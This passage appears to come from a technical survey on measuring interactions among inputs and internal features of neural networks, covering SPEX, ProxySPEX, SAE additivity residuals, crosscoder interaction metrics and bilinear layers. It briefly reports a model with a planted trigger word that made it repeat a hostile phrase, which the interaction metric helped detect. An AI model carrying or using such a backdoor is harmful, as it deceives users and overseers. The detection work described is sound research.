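3. Identify the set behind each large coefficient. To do this, repeat the 256 runs with a chosen group of words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. Switching one word at a time would reveal the set directly but require a repetition for every word. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code instead, which needs 40 repetitions for 100 words and 55 for 1,000, and can recover the set even if smaller coefficients have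 corrupted some of the signs.
4. Do all this with three independent tables. Two large coefficients that share a sum under one table will probably be separate under another. Subtract each identified coefficient from the sums it belongs to, and search again until no new ones appear.
5. Use the recovered coefficients to predict the output for any mask, or convert them into one of the interaction indices.

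For 100 words this takes $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ runs, where the 41 includes the original, unswitched version. That is several times as many runs as measuring every pair once in the intact text, but the method covers sets of up to about five words and averages over their contexts.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 movie reviews with a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. For both question-answering datasets, the output was how readily the model would still generate its original answer. They measured faithfulness as $R^2$, the share of the variation in output that the explanation predicts across 10,000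 new random masks.

| Inputs | Model runs | SPEX | Best rival index with interactions | Best single-input method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | too costly | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | too costly | 0.48 |
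| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 21,504–27,648 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | too costly | 0.53 |

The perfect score on the shortest reviews means little, because a text of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than SPEX's budget of runs. On medium-length inputs, SPEX is about as good as the best index that scores every pair. Its advantage is on long inputs, where those indices can't run. The single-input methods in the last column exclude Shapley values, whose $R^2$ fell below zero on most groups of inputs because they aren't designed to predict partly masked texts.

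SPEX still leaves the remaining 29% unexplained on the longest reviews. The classifier always gives the same output for the same masked text, so this gap must come from coefficients that SPEX missed or misestimated. SPEX recovered about 82 coefficients on those reviews, compared with about 370 on the shortest.

Annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, so the interactions can also be compared with human judgement. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and computed what share of their sentences the annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and its close relative Faith-Banzhaf at every number of masks tested. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The measure is lenient because a pair of marked sentences scores 100% even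 if the answer requires three.

A more direct test used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as important. SPEX found a four-way interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words brought the error rate close to zero. This is better evidence than a high $R^2$ because it tests a prediction on normal, readable text. Replacing four other words as a control would show whether these four matter or whether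 any rewording of that size helps.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, so that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They checked this on 20 examples each from sentiment analysis and image captioning, after running SPEX until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and counted how often the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. The average rate was consistently above 80%.

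Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform. Suppose an output is 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. It has eight coefficients, one for each subset of the three words, and they all have the same size. The output counts as perfectly hierarchical, although no word or pair has any effect without the rest. Hierarchy among coefficients therefore doesn't show that the network builds large combinations out of smaller ones, but it still makes the search easier.

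ProxySPEX masks each input at random, runs the model, and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs from the masks. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, choosing the split that most improves its predictions, so it finds a combination easily when part of it is useful by itself. The trees' Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from their splits. The largest 200 or so match the faithfulness of the full set, and the user can refit them to the original data.

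Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. For $n$ inputs, they used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ runs, or at most about 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX was roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive model fitted to the same runs, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for the small sentiment model and five times faster for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

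The trees do worse when the hierarchy is missing. In a synthetic test, Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random five-way coefficients and no lower-order ones. The trees' advantage disappeared because no first split helps on such a function.

The same procedure works for anything that can be switched off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions explained more of the variation in accuracy in later layers than in early ones, and most of this came from interactions between heads in the same layer.

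### Explanations with guarantees

SPEX and ProxySPEX estimate interactions from samples, and neither guarantees a complete answer. Some researchers instead look for a *sufficient explanation*, a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other inputs change within an allowed range. The smallest such set is the most informative.

In a purely additive network, the smallest sufficient explanation is relatively easy to find because the most that changing one input can weaken the prediction doesn't depend on the other inputs. If each input has its own allowed range, one can compute this worst-case effect for every input, then let the inputs vary one by one, starting with the least damaging, and stop when freeing another could change the prediction. The number of calls to a verifier (a program that proves bounds on a network's output) grows linearly with the number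 of inputs.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied such networks with added terms for small groups of inputs. They proved that, at some fixed group size, finding the smallest sufficient explanation becomes as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. The problem is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that every possible response satisfies this condition?" Under standard assumptions, solving the problem takes exponentially many calls to a verifier in the worst case, and each call requires solving another hard problem.

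The theorem shows that limiting the order of interactions does not always make exact explanation tractable. It does not establish that pairwise interactions alone are enough to make it intractable, and it concerns guaranteed smallest explanations, not interaction indices.

Refaeli and colleagues found two conditions that make it tractable. One is that the groups of interacting inputs are few and overlap little. The other is a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which each group may change its own copy of a shared input. Suppose three inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and we hold the first and third fixed. One term of the output depends on the first two inputs and is −2 if the second is 0 and 3 if it is 1. Another term depends on the last two inputs and is 3 if the second is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. Under the stricter definition, the second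 input can be 0 in the first term and 1 in the other, so the total can fall to −4 and the fixed inputs no longer count as sufficient. This definition allows each term to be checked separately, but the resulting explanation may include more inputs than necessary.

### Dense interactions and broken text

SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once, even when the function is simple. For example, suppose a text has 100 words and the output is $(N-50)^2$, where $N$ is the number of words kept. All 4,950 pairs of words then interact equally. On average, about 19 pairs fall into each of SPEX's 256 sums, so no single coefficient stands out. ProxySPEX's trees also have no useful first split, because no word has a coefficient of its own.

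Methods for more specialised inputs have a similar limit. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules, by fitting a compact model whose connections follow the graph. With as few as 50 runs, its Shapley values almost matched the exact ones (cosine similarity above 0.99). But distant atoms can interact in this model only through the atoms between them, so capturing dense long-range interactions requires a much larger model.

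Failures of this kind usually show up as a low $R^2$, but unnatural text is more dangerous because it can leave $R^2$ high. SPEX and ProxySPEX mask about half of the words in each run, leaving fragments of a review that rarely occur in real writing. The masks used to measure $R^2$ hide just as many words. An explanation can therefore predict the model's response to fragments very well and still misdescribe how the model processes the original sentence. Faith-Shap reduces this problem by giving more weight to nearly complete texts, but it gives just as much weight to nearly empty ones. Retesting the strongest interactions found by masking with natural replacements, as in the trolley example, is safer.

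### From a list of inputs to a mechanism

Even a correct list of interacting inputs leaves open how the network combines them. Butler and colleagues make this distinction themselves: ProxySPEX finds which combinations matter, and explaining how the model computes with them is a further task. Return to the phrase "not good", and let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are masked. Two different networks could compute

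$$-x + 2y - 3xy \qquad \text{and} \qquad -x + 2y - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1).$$

The first network multiplies the two words' signals, as attention scores do, while the second uses a threshold, as a neuron does. Both give the four scores from the beginning of this section, so every masking method returns an interaction of −3 for each. Their outputs differ only when the signals have intermediate values. If both signals are at half strength, the first network outputs −0.25 and the second 0.5. No mask on the words can produce these half-strength signals, so telling the two networks apart requires changing the signals inside them.

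## Measuring interactions among a model's internal features

An experimenter can keep, remove or rescale a feature inside a network without changing the input, so they can directly measure the second difference of any two active features.

Scoring pairs of features can change which features seem worth keeping. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several layers, on Llama-3.2-1B. One feature in the earliest layer responds to words that start with J. Ranking features by magnitude alone would have discarded it, but it had a synergy score of +0.156 with a layer-5 feature for given names. Without the J feature, the given-name feature became less reliable on names like "Jacob". The J feature's score with a feature specific to "Jacob" was −0.375, probably because both carry evidence for the same word.

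The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when the experiment starts from the intact model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model, found that joint ablations had less effect than the separate ablations added together. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. The paper concludes that the model contains no higher-order gates that need several features at once, but this doesn't follow, because an AND gate also produces ratios below 1. When both inputs to an AND neuron are on, ablating either one removes the whole output, as does ablating both, so the ratio is 0.5. For a three-input AND it is 0.33, and the third ablation adds nothing, which is close to what the study found for most triples. A ratio above 1 would have pointed to an OR gate, where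 either input alone is enough to produce the output. Computing the second difference from the outputs for all four on/off combinations of two features avoids this confusion, because it is positive for an AND and negative for an OR whichever state the experiment starts from.

Removing several features also makes a larger change than removing one, so a test for a joint effect needs a control that makes a change of the same size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a joint effect of three features that steering features one at a time did not reveal. When the experimenters suppressed all three, 7 of 72 completions kept the template of an answer but had a placeholder where the content should be. Suppressing five other triples, matched for the size of the combined change, also damaged the text, but none of the 360 completions contained the placeholder pattern.

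All of these tests examine features chosen in advance. Determining how much interactions matter among the features active on a prompt requires a measure that covers many combinations at once.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala measure how well separate effects predict the output when different subsets of SAE features are present. For one prompt, the procedure is as follows:

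1. Choose a layer and a token position, and take the 16 SAE features with the largest activations there. Each contributes its activation times its decoder direction to the activation vector.
2. Draw 384 random subsets of the 16, keeping each feature with probability one half. For each subset, subtract the contributions of the missing features, leave the rest of the activation as it was, and run the remaining layers. Record one number, usually a logit difference.
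3. Fit two models to 256 of the subsets by least squares. The first-order model is a constant plus one number for every feature kept, which makes 17 coefficients. The pairwise model adds a number for each of the 120 pairs, which makes 137.
4. Predict the output for the other 128 subsets, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of the outputs.

The result estimates the SAE Additivity Residual,

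$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a_r(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}[g(S)]},$$

where $g(S)$ is the output with only the subset $S$ kept and $a_r$ is the best approximation that uses terms for at most $r$ features. $\text{SAR}_1$ is therefore the share of the variation that separate effects leave unexplained, and $\text{SAR}_2$ is the share that remains once pairs are included.

Ma and colleagues prove that this share consists entirely of interactions. When each feature is kept half the time,

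$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{\text{Var}[g(S)]}\sum_{|B| \ge 2} \left(\tfrac14\right)^{|B|} \bar\Delta_B^2,$$

where $B$ is any set of two or more of the features and $\bar\Delta_B$ is its interaction, averaged over the states of the others. A pair's squared interaction has a weight of 1/16 and a triple's has 1/64. These terms are the squares of the Fourier coefficients that SPEX estimates for words.

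Suppose there are only two features, with these outputs:

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best first-order fit | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

The joint effect is 3, which is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, 2. Yet the fit misses each output by only 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance, 1.1875, gives an $\text{SAR}_1$ of 5.3%. The formula gives the same answer, since the interaction is 1 and $\frac{1}{16}/1.1875 = 0.053$.

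The residual is this small partly because it compares squares, and partly because the fit absorbs some of the interaction. The fit gives each feature an effect of 1.5, halfway between the 1 it adds alone and the 2 it adds when the other is present. Someone who ablated one feature at a time from the intact model would measure a drop of 2 for each and expect a drop of 4 from ablating both, but the actual drop is 3. A low residual means that some set of separate effects predicts the outputs well, but these may not be the effects measured by single ablations or by adding features one at a time.

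An additive model fits two thirds of the AND neuron's variance, leaving a residual of 33%, even though most people would call the neuron purely an interaction. A residual of 100% requires something like an exclusive OR, whose output is 1 when exactly one feature is on.

### Results in three language models

Ma and colleagues applied this to one layer in each of three models: layer 21 of Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 of Gemma-3 4B and layer 24 of Mistral-7B. They tested six behaviours in each model: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact from the CounterFact dataset, completing a name in the IOI task, and comparing two numbers. This gave 18 settings with 1,000 prompts each.

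The median $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 1.5% for IOI in Mistral to 8.2% for pronouns in Llama. As a check, the residual was also measured for a linear function of the altered activation, where it should be zero, and it was zero up to rounding error. In most settings, pairs accounted for between 60% and 90% of the residual, but for number comparison in Gemma they accounted for 28%.

The residual depends on squared errors, but many uses of features only require the right order, such as knowing which of two subsets gives the higher output. Ma and colleagues therefore also report rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over the unseen subsets. Over the 18 settings, it averaged 0.9782 for the first-order models and 0.9959 for the pairwise models, and the pairwise model scored higher in every setting. When they used each model to choose the subset with the highest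 output, the first-order choice fell short of the best by an average of 2.7% of the full output range, and the pairwise choice by 0.5%.

A model with 120 more coefficients might do better simply because it is more flexible. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, repeating the choice 50 times per prompt. The pairwise models ranked the subsets better than the typical triple model in all 18 settings. The pairwise residuals are less precise because estimating 137 coefficients from 256 outputs adds error, and Ma and colleagues advise against reading these residuals as accurate values of $\text{SAR}_2$.

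Any set of axes for the 16-dimensional subspace that the features span might give equally low residuals, because of the subspace itself or the layers after it. The comparison with rotated axes tests this possibility. Each rotated coordinate is a mixture of the 16 contributions, and the 16 mixtures have the same sum as the original contributions. Keeping all or none of the mixtures therefore gives the same activations as keeping all or none of the originals, and only the steps in between differ. The table shows six of the settings. The residuals come from 100 prompts per setting with eight rotations each, and the rank fidelities from 150 prompts.

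| Setting | Residual, SAE features | Residual, rotated | Rank fidelity, first-order | Rank fidelity, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 0.9745 | 0.9972 |
| Mistral, number comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 0.9897 | 0.9975 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 0.9751 | 0.9959 |
| Gemma, CounterFact | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 0.9851 | 0.9961 |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.1089 | 0.1488 | 0.9608 | 0.9942 |
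| Llama, number comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 0.9731 | 0.9943 |

SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, though sometimes by very little. For number comparison in Mistral, they beat the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

Over random subsets, the rotated activations have exactly the same mean and covariance as the originals, so larger changes don't explain the gap between them. However, a subset of SAE features leaves each feature either absent or at its natural strength, while a subset of mixtures can also make a feature negative or stronger than it naturally is. By a rough calculation, with 16 features, about a third are outside their natural range at any time. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the network responds to unnatural states.

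Another part may come from the effects of single features. A feature that is only on or off cannot depart from additivity by itself, however nonlinear the network's response to it. Spreading its direction over 16 mixtures turns that nonlinearity into interactions, just as the rotation of $x_1^2$ did. If so, the low residual still reflects a useful property of the SAE, that it puts the effect on one axis.

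### What near-additivity among 16 features leaves open

A list of fitted separate effects predicts well what happens when some of these 16 features are missing, and a list that also includes pairs predicts it very well. This doesn't imply that the features barely interact. Suppose the output is the number of pairs of features kept, so that 16 features give 120, two give 1 and one gives 0. No feature has any effect alone, and the whole output consists of interactions. But the random subsets usually contain around eight features, and in that range each additional feature adds about seven or eight pairs. A straight line therefore fits well, and $\text{SAR}_1$ is only 3.2%.

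The same 3.2% could also come from weak interactions. If each feature has a separate effect of 1 and the 120 pair interactions are equal in size but random in sign, a size of about 0.14 each is enough to produce it. Because the residual is the same in these cases, a report should also give the fitted pair terms and the outputs for small subsets.

The residual also depends heavily on the layer. At the earliest layers tested in the three models, residuals were between 11% and 32%. They fell between early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, the residual fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 20.0% to 25.6%. Residuals also fell in eight of nine cases when the coordinates were randomly rotated. One reason for the fall is that fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer. Another is that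 earlier layers may already have combined the features, so a test at layer 20 misses an AND computed at layer 10.

The test also changes only one token position, so later attention layers can still read information from the others. Within the chosen position, an interaction between one of the 16 features and anything left unchanged appears as a separate effect. In Gemma-3 1B, Ma and colleagues found that increasing the number of features from 6 to 20 raised the residual from 4.6% to 8.7% for number comparison and from 2.1% to 3.2% for name copying.

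In six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how often first-order predictions got the direction of a change wrong. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for $\text{SAR}_1$. Choosing an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately may therefore not reduce interactions. This fits the idea that features can be stored linearly without acting independently.

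Ma and colleagues studied how features combine outside a model's usual states. They took 16 published features that steer Llama-3.1 8B towards correct answers, and added each at a different layer with a fixed strength. They tested 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and recorded accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Steering model | Residual | Rank fidelity |
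|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Here separate effects leave almost two thirds of the variation unexplained, and pairs still leave more than a third. Pairs improved the ranking in ten of the fourteen subjects and worsened it in economics, engineering, law and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the accuracies are coarse.

This experiment differs from the main one in several ways besides adding features instead of removing them, and any of these could raise the residual. It acts at 16 layers, so a feature added early can change how the network responds to one added later. It also measures accuracy instead of a logit difference, and the features need not be active on the question. The result therefore doesn't establish that adding features causes more interaction than removing them. Whatever the cause, the separate effects of steering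 features are a poor guide to their combined effect, so anyone who wants to combine them needs to test the combination.

### The crosscoder interaction metric

SAR treats everything between the chosen layer and the output as a single function, so it cannot show where features interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) introduces a metric that scores pairs of features at individual MLP neurons. A crosscoder suits this purpose because it describes the activations before and after an MLP layer with the same set of features. *PolySAE* (2026) addresses a separate subject, interactions inside the dictionary's reconstruction, by adding product terms to an SAE's decoder.

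The metric comes from an attempt to build a compact proof, a guarantee about a model's loss that is cheaper to check than running the model on all the data. The proof needs an estimate of each MLP layer's output that considers one feature at a time, and the metric is a bound on the error of that estimate:

1. Let $u_j$ be the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ its decoder direction just before the MLP layer, and $w_k$ the input weights of neuron $k$. The feature contributes $c_{kj} = u_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j)$ to the neuron's input, and the neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}\big(\sum_j c_{kj} + b_k\big)$.
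2. Find the dominant feature $i$, the one whose contribution to this neuron on this token has the largest absolute value. Use $\text{ReLU}(c_{ki} + b_k)$ as the estimate.
3. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. The error is therefore at most $\big|\sum_{j \ne i} c_{kj}\big|$, which is at most $\sum_{j \ne i}|c_{kj}|$.
4. The neuron writes its output into the residual stream along a vector $v_k$, so multiply by that vector's length. Dividing by $N$, a measure of the typical size of the residual stream, makes layers comparable.

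Each feature other than the dominant one is responsible for one term of this bound, and that term is the metric:

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert v_k \rVert\,|c_{kj}|}{N}.$$

Averaging over neurons and tokens gives each pair of features a score.

This metric differs from the second difference, and a large score doesn't prove that two features interact. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with no bias. The output is 3 with both features, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 0 with neither, so there is no interaction. The metric is still 1, ignoring the scaling factors, because the estimate omits the smaller feature. The AND neuron gets the same score with an interaction of 1.

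The metric does set an upper limit on the interaction. Adding feature $j$ to a ReLU neuron changes the output by between 0 and $c_{kj}$, whatever else is present. The second difference is the gap between two such changes, so it can't be larger than $|c_{kj}|$. A score near zero therefore rules out an interaction at that neuron, which makes the metric useful for quickly discarding pairs before measuring the rest properly. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of features, unlike that of exact Shapley-type indices.

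One weakness of the formula is that it ignores the size of the dominant feature's contribution, so a feature that makes large contributions everywhere can score highly with many partners. In an ordinary crosscoder, the nine strongest pairs all included the same feature, which responds to negative or conflict-driven dialogue in stories. Such a ranking may reflect that feature more than its partners.

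### Training a crosscoder to have one dominant feature per neuron

The experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active on a typical token. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. That is well above the 5% it would supply if 20 features contributed equally, but the other features together still supply most of the total.

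Because the metric is differentiable, a closely related quantity can serve as a training penalty. The penalty is the average absolute contribution of every feature except the dominant one, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. A moderate penalty raised the dominant share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%.

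To test whether the dominant features account for the computation, the researchers deleted all other features at each neuron of the second MLP layer and put the resulting reconstruction back into the model. They measured performance on a scale where 0 is the loss with all of the MLP layer's features zeroed and 1 is the original model's loss. A standard crosscoder kept 10% of its full reconstruction's performance, while one with a penalty of $\lambda = 200$ kept 63% of its own.

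"Only the dominant feature" means one feature for each neuron on each token. Different neurons can have different dominant features, so many features may remain on the same token. The 63% is relative to the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which is imperfect. Raising the penalty to $\lambda = 1000$ halved the full reconstruction's score in this layer.

The 10% also does not measure nonlinearity by itself. If a layer were entirely linear and each neuron received 20 equal contributions, deleting 19 of them would also remove most of the neuron's output. A comparison with Shapley-Taylor indices, computed for the crosscoder features at every neuron, gives better evidence. In the standard crosscoder, the pair terms (which here include any effects of larger groups) made up the larger part of the neurons' responses, and the penalty shifted the balance towards single features. Ablations chosen with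 these indices gave results similar to those chosen with the less compute-intensive metric.

In tests with language-model judges, the penalised features were about as easy to describe as the standard ones. Given a short description of each feature, GPT-4o correctly classified 88% of the tokens that strongly activate it and 92% of the other tokens, compared with 90% and 91% for the standard crosscoder.

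Penalising the crosscoder changes the features that describe the network but not the network itself, so a lower interaction score doesn't show that the network uses fewer interactions than it seemed to. For the AND neuron, a crosscoder could have one feature for each input alone and a third for "both present", whose direction before the neuron is the sum of the other two. When both inputs are on, only the third feature is active. It dominates the neuron completely, so the metric falls to zero even though the network still computes an AND. The encoder now recognises the combination. Checking whether penalised features more often describe combinations of standard features would show how common this is.

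Such relabelling cannot remove every interaction. In a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number, each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component of the same frequency, and both carry information. A crosscoder for that network failed to reconstruct it once the penalty pushed the dominant share above about 60%, which is expected if the neurons depend on both components. This contrast with the story model suggests that the point at which reconstruction fails might show how much mixing a network requires.

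### Clusters, a planted trigger and the limits of the metric

The metric can also group features. The experimenters used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the 1,536 features in one layer into 73 clusters based on their interaction scores. One cluster consisted of 17 features for key objects in a sentence. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates, four of which came from other clusters. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

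That shows the features in each cluster share some meaning, but not that they form a circuit. Features with similar directions affect the same neurons and tend to have similar meanings. The strongest pairs in the penalised crosscoder included a feature for "loved" with one for "liked", and two features for "to" before a verb. Running the same test on clusters based on directional similarity would show how much the interaction scores add. The lists of top pairs suggest some difference, since ranking by directional similarity mostly returned near-duplicates, while the interaction metric also paired features with different meanings.

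One model had a planted trigger word that made it repeat a hostile phrase. The trigger and some tokens of the phrase had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

The metric has so far covered only MLP layers, not interactions in attention or normalisation. In the story model, fidelity also falls with depth. With all features kept, the reconstruction scored above 0.9 at the first MLP layer but only 0.13 at the last, so analysing feature interactions there describes little of what the network does. The models tested are also small. The trade-off between the dominant share and reconstruction error looked similar in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but the tests of which features carry the computation come from the 33-million-parameter story model, whose neurons are known to be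 easier to interpret than those of larger models.

### Why the two results need not conflict

In one study, the features' separate effects explain well over 90% of the variation in most settings. In the other, deleting all but one feature at each neuron removes 90% of a standard crosscoder's performance. Both results can hold for the same network because interactions inside neurons can cancel before they reach the output.

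Let $z = x_1 + x_2$, and consider a layer that computes $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$. This always equals $z$, so the layer is exactly additive. Now let $x_1$ be 2 when on, let $x_2$ be −1 when on, and let each be 0 when off:

| | Neither | $x_1$ only | $x_2$ only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(z)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
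| Layer output | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron has an interaction of −1, and subtracting one neuron from the other cancels these interactions, so $\text{SAR}_1$ for the layer is zero. Yet keeping only the dominant feature, $x_1$, at both neurons gives an output of 2, twice the correct value. Interactions in real layers won't cancel this exactly, but a layer with thousands of neurons has many chances for partial cancellation.

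The studies also intervene in very different ways. The SAR experiments remove only about eight features at one token, mostly at layers where little computation remains, while the dominant-feature test removes nearly all of every neuron's input. The studies use different dictionaries, and their models differ in size by a factor of more than 100.

Running both procedures on the same layer of the same model would help distinguish between these explanations. If the neurons had strong second differences while the layer's output stayed nearly additive, cancellation would be the likely reason. If the output also had a high residual, the low values in the 18 settings would be due more to the choice of late layers, the small number of features or the SAEs themselves.

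## Reading interactions from weights and from decoders with product terms

To find an interaction by masking or ablation, someone has to choose the features, run the model on the right combinations of them and compare the outputs. If a layer consists of products, running these combinations is unnecessary, because every interaction the layer can compute can be read from its weights. Researchers have applied the same idea to the tools that describe a network, either by adding product terms to an autoencoder or by splitting a network's weight matrices into simple parts.

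### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input,

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A third matrix then maps the result back into the residual stream. Many current language models use a close relative in their MLP layers, the gated linear unit, which applies an activation function to one of the two factors before multiplying. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to read interactions from the weights once that activation function is gone.

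If $w$ and $v$ are matching rows of $W$ and $V$, one entry of the output is $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. Multiplying this out gives a quadratic form $x^\top Q x$, a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, $w = (1, 2+\sqrt3)$ and $v = (1, 2-\sqrt3)$ give

$$x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With inputs of 0 or 1, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 6, so the interaction is 4, twice the off-diagonal entry of $Q$. More generally, if two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ change by $a$ and $b$, their interaction is exactly $2ab\,d_1^\top Q d_2$. Everything else in $x$ cancels, so the interaction doesn't depend on the starting point or the other features. Within the layer, pairwise interactions fully account for any interaction among three features.

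To study an output direction that spans many entries, such as a logit or an SAE feature, one adds up the entries' matrices with the appropriate weights. The sum is still a single symmetric matrix $Q$, and it has an eigendecomposition:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Here the $v_i$ are directions at right angles to each other, called eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight of each squared term. The example has eigenvalues 3 and −1:

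$$x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = 3\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

The eigenvectors don't interact with each other. The eigendecomposition is exact for every input because a bilinear layer is quadratic everywhere. It is most useful when only a few eigenvalues are large, since a matrix with hundreds of rows then reduces to a few directions. The matrix's off-diagonal entries are more useful for questions about particular named features, because an eigenvector usually mixes several features.

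The eigenvalues can also show that a layer multiplies two separate quantities. The matrix for $2cx_1x_2$ has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are $c$ and $-c$. Two large eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggest such a product.

The analysis above describes one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row can produce interactions among four features, and each further layer can double that number. Attention and normalisation add other nonlinearities. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so it can't represent a feature's linear effect. Adding biases to both factors restores linear and constant terms.

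### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a single bilinear layer. Each digit's logit has its own matrix with only a few large eigenvalues. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The strongest negative eigenvectors respond to shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across retraining runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

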